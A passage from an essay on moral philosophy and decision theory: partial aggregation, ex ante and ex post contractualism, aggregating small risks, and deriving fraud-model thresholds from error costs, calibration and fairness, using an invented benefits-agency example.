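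The reply makes the pattern less strange, but the view still produces a cycle when we compare two options at a time. It ranks saving the fingers above preventing the paraplegias, preventing the paraplegias above preventing the death, and preventing the death above saving the fingers. Privitera (2017) argues that Voorhoeve does not solve two problems that this cycle creates.

Tomlin is less troubled, because even utilitarians can face such a cycle. Suppose a manager must give a prize to Ann, Ben or Cal. Everyone else would be happiest if Ann won, then Ben, then Cal, but Cal would be especially miserable about losing to Ann. To maximise happiness, the manager should choose Ann over Ben, Ben over Cal, and Cal over Ann. An official who uses partial aggregation should therefore consider all the available thresholds together before discarding any claims, because comparing them in pairs may never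 settle which one to use.

### Three islands in the fog

The same cycle drives a newer puzzle. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, imagines a ship carrying medicine to one of three islands. Without it, the only person on island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Fog hides the ship's position, but the captain knows that there are three equally likely possibilities:

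- The ship is near A and can also reach B.
- The ship is near B and can also reach C.
- The ship is near C and can also reach A.

Reaching the farther island takes longer, and the delay is stressful for whoever is waiting.

If the captain accepts partial aggregation, the farther island is the right choice in all three positions. Near A, the 1,000 arms outweigh the death. Near B, the million fingers outweigh the arms. Near C, the death on A takes priority because the fingers are irrelevant to it. So the captain can conclude, without knowing the ship's position, that it should go to the farther island.

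The islanders would all disagree, because each has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever rule the captain follows, and going to the nearer island spares them the delay. The captain has to reject either a choice that is right in every possible position or one that gives everybody better prospects. Kowalczyk expects some readers to give up partial aggregation and others to give up one of those two principles.

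Full aggregation and anti-aggregation both avoid this puzzle, because neither ranks the islands in a cycle. The case shows that "discard the small claims" is an incomplete instruction when outcomes are uncertain, because an agency must also decide whether to compare people's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or the harms they finally suffer (ex post). The case is too contrived to show that an agency will meet the problem often.

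### Many small decisions

Horton has also argued that partial aggregation goes wrong over a series of decisions. In a simple example, the council of a town with 10,000 residents considers 10,000 measures, one after another. Each measure spares a different resident a £1,000 loss and costs everybody else 20p. If 20p is irrelevant beside £1,000, the council should adopt every measure. By the end, each resident has avoided losing £1,000 but paid about £2,000.

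Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, thinks Horton has found that partial aggregation conflicts with certain principles about how choices over time should fit together, and that those principles are mistaken. A council might prefer the more practical answer of voting on the whole package. Each resident then stands to lose about £1,000 overall, so nobody's claim is trivial.

### What people think

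Partial aggregation matches many people's judgements, though the evidence is thin. Voorhoeve reports an online survey that asked 532 people whether preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a young adult's life, and whether preventing enough day-long mild headaches could. About 64% said yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, as partial aggregation implies, while 31% said no to both and 4% said yes to both. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably over-represents people interested in the subject.

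He also points to a public outcry in Oregon in 1990. Officials deciding which treatments to fund under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, had ranked them by cost-effectiveness, and capping teeth came ahead of treating fatal appendicitis. The outcry is good evidence that people object to letting many minor benefits outweigh a life, but anti-aggregationists would have objected just as strongly.

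Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested a different alternative to adding up benefits. They showed American adults three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups, and asked which proposal was the best compromise. In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
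|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A utilitarian who treats each dollar as equally valuable picks Proposal 2, which has the largest sum. The researchers' contractualist rule, the Nash Product, multiplies the groups' benefits and favours Proposal 3. Multiplying penalises any proposal that leaves one group with very little. Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life.

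Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, and three of the conditions used charts to make the numbers easier to compare. Where the two rules disagreed, participants without charts chose the Nash Product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the utilitarian one in 37 (17%). With charts, the Nash Product's share rose to 67–76%, and the utilitarian share was 11–18%. Random guessing would give each proposal 33%. One chart displayed the sums as areas, which should have helped the utilitarian rule, but people who saw only that chart still chose the Nash Product's proposal 76% of the time. The results with charts are more reliable, because participants without them often missed the best proposal even when both rules agreed on it.

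These results count against simply adding up benefits, but they are not evidence for partial aggregation. The groups were always the same size, so nobody had to weigh one person's ruin against tiny losses to millions. The Nash Product also counts every benefit, however small. If applied to individuals, it would let one person's benefit fall from 101 to 1 so that 464 others could each go from 100 to 101. People asked for the best compromise between groups may also answer differently from people asked whom to save.

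### Where the saved money goes

Partial aggregation initially favours the claimants at the invented benefits agency. If the £6 million saved by the loose threshold goes back to taxpayers, each gets 20p, which is irrelevant beside an innocent person's eviction. The strict threshold fails for the same reason, as it does under anti-aggregation.

The answer may change if the government spends the money. If saving a household from eviction costs £3,000, £6 million would save 2,000 households. Their claims are relevant because they face the same harm as the worst-affected claimants. Voorhoeve makes a similar point about health care. A few untreated colds turn into life-threatening lung infections, and those patients have relevant claims, even though treating colds seems a trivial use of public money.

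Suppose 350 of the 3,500 extra people wrongly suspended would lose their homes and the other 3,150 would go without money for food or rent for some weeks. If that hardship is half as bad as an eviction, the suspensions do as much harm as 1,925 evictions, and the loose threshold is slightly better. If it is two-thirds as bad, they do as much harm as 2,450 evictions, and the strict threshold is better. These figures are invented, but an agency could estimate real ones.

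An official could make almost any saving look relevant by naming the most urgent thing it might buy, so the agency should ask what would go unfunded without the saving. If the £6 million would go into a general budget, the agency would find it hard to show that the money would protect anyone from eviction. Voorhoeve and Steuwer also limit their arguments to helping people who face harm. Anyone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it should therefore demand a larger benefit than these calculations suggest before accepting more wrongful suspensions.

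Partial aggregation is more useful to the bank that holds suspicious payments. Annoying phone calls are irrelevant compared with the loss of somebody's life savings, however many customers receive them. But if holding more payments would save one customer from ruin and cause fifty others to lose the houses they were buying, the bank can add up the fifty losses and weigh the total against the one customer's ruin, whereas an anti-aggregationist would compare each loss with the ruin separately.

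Neither organisation knows whom its errors will hurt. Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raises an average honest claimant's risk of wrongful suspension by only about 0.35 percentage points, and defenders of partial aggregation disagree about whether such a small risk weakens a person's claim.

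## Allowing for risk before anyone knows who will be hurt

Unlike a caseworker who suspends one claimant, an official who sets a threshold for software to apply to a million claims doesn't know whose income will stop. The extra 0.35% risk of suspension from loosening the threshold looks negligible to each honest claimant, but thousands of them will almost certainly be suspended as a result. If the claimants' risks were independent, the number would very probably fall between 3,300 and 3,700.

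The official can therefore judge the same change ex ante, by the small extra risk that each claimant runs, or ex post, by the thousands of people who lose their income. Both descriptions of the change are true.

### The same threshold judged twice

Suppose a wrongful suspension is 8,000 times as bad as losing 20p. On the ex ante view, each honest claimant's 0.35% risk of wrongful suspension gives them a claim about 28 times as strong as a taxpayer's. On the ex post view, the 3,500 people who are wrongly suspended each have a claim 8,000 times as strong as a taxpayer's.

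| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| People with a claim against the loose threshold | 990,000 | 3,500 |
| Strength of each claim | 28 | 8,000 |
| Total | 28 million | 28 million |
| Strength of each taxpayer's claim | 1 | 1 |
| Taxpayers' total | 30 million | 30 million |

The totals are the same ex ante and ex post, so a utilitarian loosens the threshold either way, but the difference matters to someone who discards weak claims before adding. By Voorhoeve's test, a claim counts if a person could decently put it before the stronger one. Few people would say that you must give up 20p to spare a stranger a loss worth less than £6, so ex ante the taxpayers' claims count, and the totals favour the loose threshold by 30 million to 28 million. Ex post, the stronger claim is a lost income, so the 20p claims are discarded and the strict threshold is better.

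An anti-aggregationist still prefers the strict threshold on either view, because 28 is more than 1. That would change if the agency shared the £6 million among honest claimants instead of taxpayers. Each would get about £6.06, a gain of 30 in return for a risk worth 28. The average claimant would then have better prospects under the loose threshold, although 3,500 claimants would lose their income so that the others could have about £6 each.

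### What each person would choose

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that we should choose whatever gives everyone better prospects. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill one million children unless they all receive one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
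- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail 1,000 others, whose names we know.

Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The expected outcome for a child called Ann is then worth 9.99 with Vaccine 2 and 8 with Vaccine 1, so anyone who cared only about Ann would pick Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so Frick picks Vaccine 2 for all of them. He can tell the parents of those who die that it was the best choice for their child at the time. He could not say this to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 is certain to fail, and he ranks that vaccine last. A contractualist who looks at outcomes picks Vaccine 1, because some children are virtually certain to die with either of the others and death is worse than a paralysed leg.

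Looking only at outcomes could also forbid much of ordinary life. If a vaccine against a serious but non-fatal disease carried a one-in-a-million risk of death, giving it to 100 million children would kill about 100 of them, yet most parents would want it. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles which truly avoid adding up harms would rule out all action if we applied them to everyday risks.

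### What full information would change

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) reject Frick's kind of reasoning. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, are going blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give both of them the same medicine, chosen from two. The first would leave each child with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8. The second is risky. It would leave one child with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get the better outcome. The risky medicine therefore offers each child an expected 0.825, which makes it better for both ex ante.

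Suppose Teresa knew that Bill would be unlucky. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she rightly gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off, so she would choose the equal medicine. She would also choose it if she knew that Adam would be unlucky. Since she would make the same choice in either case, they conclude that she should make it even without knowing who will be unlucky.

This argument makes it harder for the benefits agency to justify loosening the threshold. If officials would refuse to do so once they knew which 3,500 people would be ruined, whoever those people were, then not knowing who they are is a poor reason to go ahead. The argument has no force against utilitarians, who would loosen the threshold even if they knew the names. It also doesn't apply when only one person is at risk, because full information could then favour either option. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can therefore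 accept a gamble for Ann alone and still reject Frick's step from Ann to a million children.

Someone defending Frick's view could reply that an equal chance makes an unequal result fairer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for this: Teresa can treat "lost, but had a fair chance" as a better outcome than "lost, and never had a chance", and might then choose the risky medicine. But they also point out that a chance that comes to nothing improves nobody's life. For example, a suspended claimant may agree that the risk was fair and still have no money for rent.

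The disagreement affects public decisions. In 2009 an American task force recommended against routine breast screening for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials should also consider the women who would end up worst off, namely those with undiagnosed cancer.

### Victims whose fate is already settled

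Ignorance about who will be hurt is different from real chance. Three cases by Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, which Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses at length, separate the two. In each, a government can prevent a catastrophe either by costing a known man in Florida his leg or by putting 40 million Californians at risk of death:

- In Dust, a cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is.
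- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will kill exactly one Californian by pure chance.
- In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and has a one-in-40-million chance of firing, so there is a 63% chance that at least one person will die.

Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both Dust and Wheel, because some real person will die otherwise. Steuwer agrees about Dust, where one particular person faces certain death whether or not anyone can name them. In Wheel, he thinks nobody has more than a tiny claim until the wheel spins, so the government may put the Californians at risk.

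A fraud model is much more like Dust than Wheel. It normally gives the same claim the same score, so an honest claimant whose existing claim scores between the two thresholds is certain to lose their payments if the agency loosens the threshold. The 0.35% only describes what officials know before they look at the scores. On Steuwer's view, that claimant's objection is therefore almost as strong as if the agency had picked them by name. People who have not yet claimed are in a different position because their circumstances, and so their scores, may still change.

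*The ex ante pareto principle* (Mahtani, 2017) raises the more general problem that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe the person. The same claimant has a 0.35% risk if described as "an honest claimant" and a 100% risk if described as "an honest claimant who scores between the thresholds". *Frege's puzzle and the ex ante Pareto principle* (2020) finds that almost every policy choice allows rival descriptions of this kind. Anyone who defends a threshold by pointing to small individual risks needs a reason for choosing the description that makes them small.

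Cost may be such a reason. According to Rüger, Frick would allow a vaccine that is certain to fail some children if finding out which ones would be very expensive. But the agency can list the 6,500 claims between its thresholds with a simple search, and could investigate a sample of them before it suspends anyone. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that if Teresa can easily find out who will lose, she must do so and can't use her ignorance as an excuse.

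### Known victims and unknown ones

The ex ante view also gives known victims a surprising advantage over unknown ones. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped underground, or spend the money on safety and cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Better safety would save two lives on average. Frick would still rescue Jones, because Jones faces certain death, while better safety would lower each of the other miners' risk by only two percentage points.

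If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save about 20 lives, but nobody's individual claim would be stronger. Frick accepts that with enough miners, the company should let Jones die. He explains this by adding a separate reason to promote people's wellbeing, which can override the comparison of individual claims. Rüger finds this too convenient, since someone who judges by outcomes could also add a separate reason to escape the vaccine problem.

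In Rüger's own objection to Frick's view, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. You must let him fire either at the ordinary box, killing the hostage inside, or at the reinforced boxes, permanently disfiguring the 25 hostages in them. Disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist would say you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage's life has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain fires at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the reinforced ones. Because the first option is better for each hostage in expectation, Frick's view implies that you should let him fire at the ordinary box, even though this will kill someone.

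Every hostage would ask for that choice, which is a serious point in its favour. But painting the boxes black doesn't change what any bullet will do. The result also depends on how many other hostages there are, even though contractualists wanted to stop many small harms from together outweighing a death. An agency would be in a similar position if it refused to ruin one claimant whose file it had opened, but accepted thousands of equally certain victims because it hadn't opened theirs.

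### Small risks that build up

If the agency ignored any risk below some level, such as 1%, it would see no difference between the strict and loose thresholds, although the loose one wrongly suspends eight times as many people. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, warns that anyone who ignores improbable outcomes becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Their decisions also depend on how they divide up the possibilities.

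One way to divide them is by time. If the agency scored every claim monthly and each check carried an independent extra risk of 0.35%, an honest person who claimed for five years would have about a 19% chance of at least one additional wrongful suspension. The five-year policy would therefore fail the 1% test even though each monthly check would pass it. In practice the checks would not be independent, because whatever made a claim look suspicious one month would often still be there the next. Fewer people would then be wrongly suspended, but some of them would be suspended repeatedly.

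The ex ante view can account for this if officials apply it to a person's prospects over the whole time they depend on the agency. It gives the wrong answer when officials approve one small risk after another without working out the combined risk to the same person.

### When some people carry most of the risk

The 0.35% is an average, and it may be that hardly anyone faces exactly that risk. Suppose that 50,000 of the honest claimants have recently moved house and that they make up 2,000 of the 3,500 extra victims. Suppose also, as in the earlier version, that the agency pays out the £6 million to honest claimants, so that each of them gains 30.

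| | Recent movers | Other honest claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 50,000 | 940,000 |
| Extra victims | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Extra risk | 4% | 0.16% |
| Expected harm | 320 | 13 |
| Gain from the payment | 30 | 30 |
| Overall change in prospects | −290 | +17 |

The agency can no longer tell everyone that the loose threshold was in their interest. Frick's method now supports the strict threshold, because a mover's 290 is much more than anyone else's 17. If the money goes to taxpayers instead, a mover's risk is as bad as losing £64, and it is far less obvious that a taxpayer could decently put 20p ahead of that risk.

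Real systems make more errors about some groups than others, as tests of police face matching have found. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that we can't break routine risks down into identical individual gambles the way Frick does with his vaccines. It also argues that the ex ante view fails to explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky practices should be compensated. If the risk was in someone's interest, it is hard to see from that view alone what the agency owes them if they are harmed.

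An agency that wants to use an ex ante defence should therefore calculate the risk separately for groups that its model is likely to treat differently. The defence tends to weaken as the groups get smaller. If each group is a single claimant with a known score, the honest people whose scores fall between the thresholds are certain to be suspended.

### The Texans and the New Yorkers

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, tries to combine the two views. In his central case, you can either save 100 Texans from certain death or remove a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will die. Removing the risk saves 800 lives on average, but the most common ex ante and ex post versions of partial aggregation favour saving the Texans, because a one-in-10,000 risk seems too weak a claim to count against certain death.

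Francis would protect the New Yorkers. He begins with an easier choice between saving Ted, a Californian who will otherwise die, and saving the 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick to die out of the eight million. Surely we should save the 800, so each New Yorker's one-in-10,000 risk must count against Ted's certain death. Francis adds that the strength of one person's claim can't depend on how many other people could be saved along with them. Each New Yorker faces the same risk whether a lottery will kill exactly 800 of them or there is a small chance that all eight million die together, so if that risk counts against Ted, it also counts against the Texans.

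Francis rejects the ex post view on the same principle. Suppose 99 million people each hold one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. You can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Someone who judges by outcomes would stop the lottery because there is a 99% chance that someone will die, and would give the broken fingers no weight. But if only one person, Bill, held a ticket, almost everyone would prevent the broken fingers, since we already accept a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian when we drive someone to hospital. Bill's risk is the same in both cases, so Francis thinks his claim can't become stronger just because other people also hold tickets.

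His solution is to measure the strength of a claim in two ways. The expected harm determines how much a claim adds to the total and whether it can rule out weaker claims. The worst harm the person might suffer determines whether a stronger claim can rule it out. A small risk of death therefore always counts against certain death, but it can't stop somebody's broken finger from counting.

At the benefits agency, an honest claimant's claim would count as 28 when it is added to others or used to exclude them, and as 8,000 when deciding whether other claims exclude it. If a 20p claim is large enough to count against a claim of 28, Francis's view favours the loose threshold, as the ordinary ex ante view does. The two views disagree if the agency has to choose between restoring the incomes of 100 known claimants and fixing a software fault that will wrongly suspend 3,500 unknown ones. On the ordinary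 view, the agency should disregard the 0.35% risks and help the 100. On Francis's view, it should add up the risks and fix the fault, which seems clearly better.

Francis's view can imply that we should prevent a migraine for everyone in Texas even if one random Californian will die as a result. The philosopher Joe Horton thinks it would be bizarre to put a known person's life before any number of trivial harms but not do the same for an unknown person's. Francis replies with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. From the industry's share of the world economy, he estimates that pollution from making them might kill between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that we should stop making them. If the factories instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, stopping would seem much more reasonable. People do react differently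 to the two cases, but perhaps only because they find it easier to sympathise with someone they can name.

Francis also has to choose which description of a person to use in setting their risk. He says it should match the person's own assessment, but he offers this answer only for cases in which everyone has the same information. Claimants and a benefits agency have different information, because claimants know whether they are honest and the agency knows their scores.

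### Writing the sum as a formula

Beckers and colleagues turn some of these ideas into a calculation. They start with one person in a situation with no uncertainty. If a decision causes the person to end up with wellbeing *u* when an alternative would have given them *u′*, and *d* is their default level of wellbeing, the harm is

max(0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*).

So the harm is how far the person's outcome falls below the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. When several alternatives would have been better, the harm is the largest of these gaps.

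The simplest way to include risk is to multiply the harm in each possible situation by its probability and add up the results to get the expected harm. Minimising expected harm can lead to a different choice from maximising expected wellbeing. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable at a wellbeing of 0.5, while surgery either cures them, worth 1, or kills them, worth 0, with a small probability *p*. Surgery has the higher expected wellbeing if *p* is below one half. But if the patient has got used to life on the drug, 0.5 is a reasonable default against which to measure harm. The drug then does no harm, while surgery has an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so minimising expected harm favours the drug.

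Beckers and colleagues think the plain sum sometimes gives unreasonable answers. They imagine driverless cars that have a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A fast, safe trip is worth 1, a slower one 0.9, and death −1,000,000. The expected value is about 0 at full speed and 0.4 at the lower speed, which favours driving slowly. Yet most people want the faster car even when they know the figures. They propose replacing each probability *P* with a weight *w*(*P*). If drivers treat a one-in-two-million risk as zero, the faster car does less weighted harm.

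The weights can also make a risk count for more. Beckers and colleagues use this to answer Norcross's argument that five million one-in-a-million risks of death are worse than one death but better than five million headaches. When people compare the risks with headaches, they think of a drive to the pharmacy, which they treat as safe, but when they compare the risks with a death, they think of poisonous gas, which frightens them. They give the same probability a different weight in each comparison, so the apparent cycle disappears.

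That account of how people think is plausible, but it is a doubtful guide for an agency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the number of deaths rose. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers must consider which weights are justified as well as which ones people use. If the agency ignored a small risk as those drivers did, giving a 0.35% risk a weight of zero, it would leave 3,500 wrongful suspensions out of its calculation.

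Their other change to the plain sum is more useful to someone setting a threshold. They add up everyone's harm, then add a penalty *α* if any group on a list drawn up in advance has an average harm more than *β* above the average for everyone. Suppose the agency puts recent movers on the list and sets *β* at 100. Under the loose threshold, movers face an average harm of at least 320, compared with 32 for all honest claimants, so the penalty applies. Under the strict threshold, the penalty could not apply even if all 500 victims were movers, because the average harm to movers would be only 80.

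If the savings go to taxpayers, the loose threshold does 28 million in extra harm to claimants and the strict one does 30 million to taxpayers. The loose threshold is still better with a penalty of 1 million, but not with one of 5 million. The agency would have to decide how bad it is to put the risk on one group before it could use the formula to choose a threshold.

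## Turning a judgement about harms into a cut-off score

The benefits agency can calculate its threshold once it has decided how bad each kind of error is. Suppose its model gives a claim a probability *p* of being fraudulent. If the agency pays the claim, there is a probability *p* that it has missed a fraud, which costs C_FN. If it suspends the claim, there is a probability 1 − *p* that the claimant is honest, which costs C_FP. Suspending does less harm on average when

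*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP.

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how harmful one error is relative to the other. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, give the example of false positives four times as harmful as false negatives, which puts the threshold at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. An organisation that acts on any probability above one half is therefore treating a wrongful accusation and a missed case as equally harmful, even if nobody there believes they are. Developers can make the same assumption without noticing, because 0-1 loss, a standard measure of a model's mistakes, counts both errors equally, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains.

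### Pricing a wrongful suspension

At the invented agency, a missed fraud costs £2,000. The threshold then depends on how bad the agency thinks a wrongful suspension is. If the agency values a wrongful suspension at £6,000, it is treating one as just as bad as 30,000 taxpayers losing 20p each.

| Value of a wrongful suspension | Threshold |
|---|---|
| £1,714 | 0.46 |
| £2,000 | 0.50 |
| £6,000 | 0.75 |
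| £18,000 | 0.90 |
| £198,000 | 0.99 |

Only 46% of the claims that the loose threshold adds are fraudulent, so loosening the threshold is worthwhile only if the harm of a wrongful suspension is valued at less than about £1,714. If that harm is valued at £6,000, loosening the threshold saves £6 million and does £21 million of harm.

People who disagree about how heavily to weigh one error against another can still agree on a table that lists the threshold for each weight. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, sets the weight of one error at 1 and tries seven weights for the other, from 0.1 to 9. The threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.10 as that weight rises. If an agency published its results this way, critics could look up the threshold that matches their own view of the harm.

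Costs don't have to be in money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as other possibilities, but warns that all the costs must start from the same baseline. This rule is easy to break by accident. An official might count £2,000 as a cost when the agency misses a fraud and another £2,000 as a benefit when it stops one. Counting the same money twice lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.6.

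The costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan imagines a bank that loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a payment loses the bank $20 if it annoys a genuine customer and gains it $20 if it stops a thief. The bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%. For a $1,000 payment the threshold is about 4%, so it can be rational to refuse one that is 95% likely to be genuine.

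The benefits agency could similarly use a lower threshold for larger claims and a higher one for claimants with no savings. If the harm of a wrongful suspension is valued at £18,000 for somebody with no savings and £1,000 for somebody with plenty, their thresholds are 0.9 and 0.33. This puts the risk on the people who can best bear it. However, the agency would suspend some people who are probably honest on the grounds that they could cope, and many of them would reasonably resent that.

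### Making sure that the scores are probabilities

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 800 of every 1,000 claims that score 0.8 are fraudulent. Silva Filho and colleagues trace the idea to weather forecasting and reproduce a table from 1920. In it, forecasters gave a 40–49% chance of rain on 15 occasions, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%. With only 15 forecasts, a gap that small could easily be luck, so an agency needs many cases with known outcomes at each score level.

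Models are often overconfident, which means that their scores are too extreme. If only 70% of the claims that score 0.9 are fraudulent, an agency with a threshold of 0.75 will suspend them all when it should suspend none. To correct this, its analysts can compare scores with outcomes in past cases that they did not use to train the model, and fit a curve that converts each score into a probability. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the popular logistic curve suits underconfident models but can make overconfident ones worse, while the more flexible beta curves can handle both.

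A much larger error can come from the base rate. Because fraud is rare, developers often train a model on a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims. In that sample, a score of 0.9 means nine frauds for every honest claim. But at the invented agency honest claims are 99 times as common as frauds, so the same score means nine frauds for every 99 honest claims, or about an 8% probability of fraud. Elkan gives a general formula for this correction, which assumes that fraudulent and honest claims each look the same in the sample as in real life. An agency that skipped the correction would think it was wronging one in ten of the people who score 0.9, but it would actually be wronging eleven in twelve.

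*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the formula does not apply to scores that only rank cases, such as those in face matching. For these scores, an organisation can try every possible cut-off on past cases with known outcomes, add up the weighted harm from the errors each would have made, and choose the one with the lowest total. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls this thresholding. But somebody has to repeat the search whenever the weights change. With calibrated probabilities, developers can finish the model first and leave the weights to whoever is responsible for the policy, an advantage that *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) also stresses.

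To use either method, an agency has to know the truth about past cases, and it mostly knows this for the cases it investigated. To learn how often low-scoring claims are fraudulent, an agency has to investigate some of them at random.

Calibration also holds only on average. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains that true probabilities can vary among cases with the same score. Suppose 1,000 claims score 0.8, but the true probability is 0.65 for the half from people who recently moved house and 0.95 for the rest. The score is calibrated overall, yet with a threshold of 0.75 the agency suspends the 500 claims from recent movers, which it should leave alone. It should therefore check calibration within each group for which the scores might be too high or too low.

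Even if the scores are calibrated within every group, a single threshold will usually give each group a different false positive rate. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) illustrates this with COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will be rearrested. If courts detain everyone who scores 8 or above, the false positive rate is higher for black defendants, who have a higher rearrest rate. To equalise the rates, courts would have to detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same score, who are equally likely to be rearrested. The formula for the threshold gives no reason to do this unless a wrongful detention is worse for one group than for the other, as it might be if one group has less money to fall back on.

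### Actions that also harm the guilty

The first formula assumes that a correct decision does no harm. This is roughly right when the agency stops a payment that somebody was never entitled to, but it is wrong for preventive detention, because jail is as unpleasant for a person who would have committed a crime as for one who would not. If detention does harm *D* to everyone detained and prevents harm *V* when the person would otherwise have offended, it does more good than harm only when *p* × *V* is greater than *D*. The second formula is therefore

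*p* > *D* / *V*.

Both formulas come from a more general one that puts a cost on all four outcomes, including correct flags (C_TP) and innocent cases that the system leaves alone (C_TN):

*p* > (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP).

This is the first formula if neither kind of correct decision causes harm, and the second if acting causes harm *D* whether or not the flag is correct.

The choice between the two formulas can change the answer. Suppose that a period in jail is exactly as bad as the crime it might prevent. The first formula allows detention at any probability above 50%, but the second doesn't allow it even if the crime is certain. The second formula also rules out detention at every probability if jail is worse than the crime.

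Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, argue that the second formula is the right one for people awaiting trial in the United States. The courts justify pretrial detention by its benefits to public safety and do not allow it as a punishment, so the detainee's suffering must count in full. They acknowledge a strong intuition that it can be unjust to give a defendant's wellbeing the same weight as that of a person the defendant has credibly threatened. But anyone who discounts the detainee's suffering because the detainee is probably guilty is treating the detainee as already convicted.

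### Ten guilty people for one innocent

Both formulas need a judgement about how bad each harm is. The best-known is from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the first formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. According to the blog Quantitative Jurisprudence, Kaplan introduced in 1968 this way of deriving a standard of proof. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) reports that writers have used Blackstone's remark to support a criminal standard of between 90% and 99%.

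*To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* (Uhl, 2023) lists other ratios, including Benjamin Franklin's 100 to one, which puts the threshold at 99%, and Charles Dickens's "several thousand". Felix Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police, thought it better to execute ten innocent people than to spare one guilty one, which would mean convicting anyone with more than a 9% chance of guilt. It may be a mistake to read any of these ratios as instructions. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) find it curious that courts refuse to define "reasonable doubt" yet readily endorse exact ratios of errors.

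The ratio is also ambiguous, because it could describe how bad the two errors are or how many of each a court should expect to make. DeKay shows in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) that a 91% threshold does not generally produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The number of errors also depends on how clear the evidence is. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people who are each 95% likely to be guilty and 1,000 who are each 5% likely. With a 91% threshold, it convicts the first group, including 50 innocent people, and acquits the second, including 50 guilty people, a ratio of one to one. If the people in the second group were each 50% likely to be guilty, the court would free 500 guilty people at the same threshold, and the ratio would be ten to one.

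The benefits agency could easily make this mistake. Its strict threshold misses 5,000 frauds and wrongly suspends 500 people, a ratio of exactly ten to one. That ratio does not show that the agency treats a wrongful suspension as ten times as bad as a missed fraud, though an official might cite it as proof that the agency meets Blackstone's standard.

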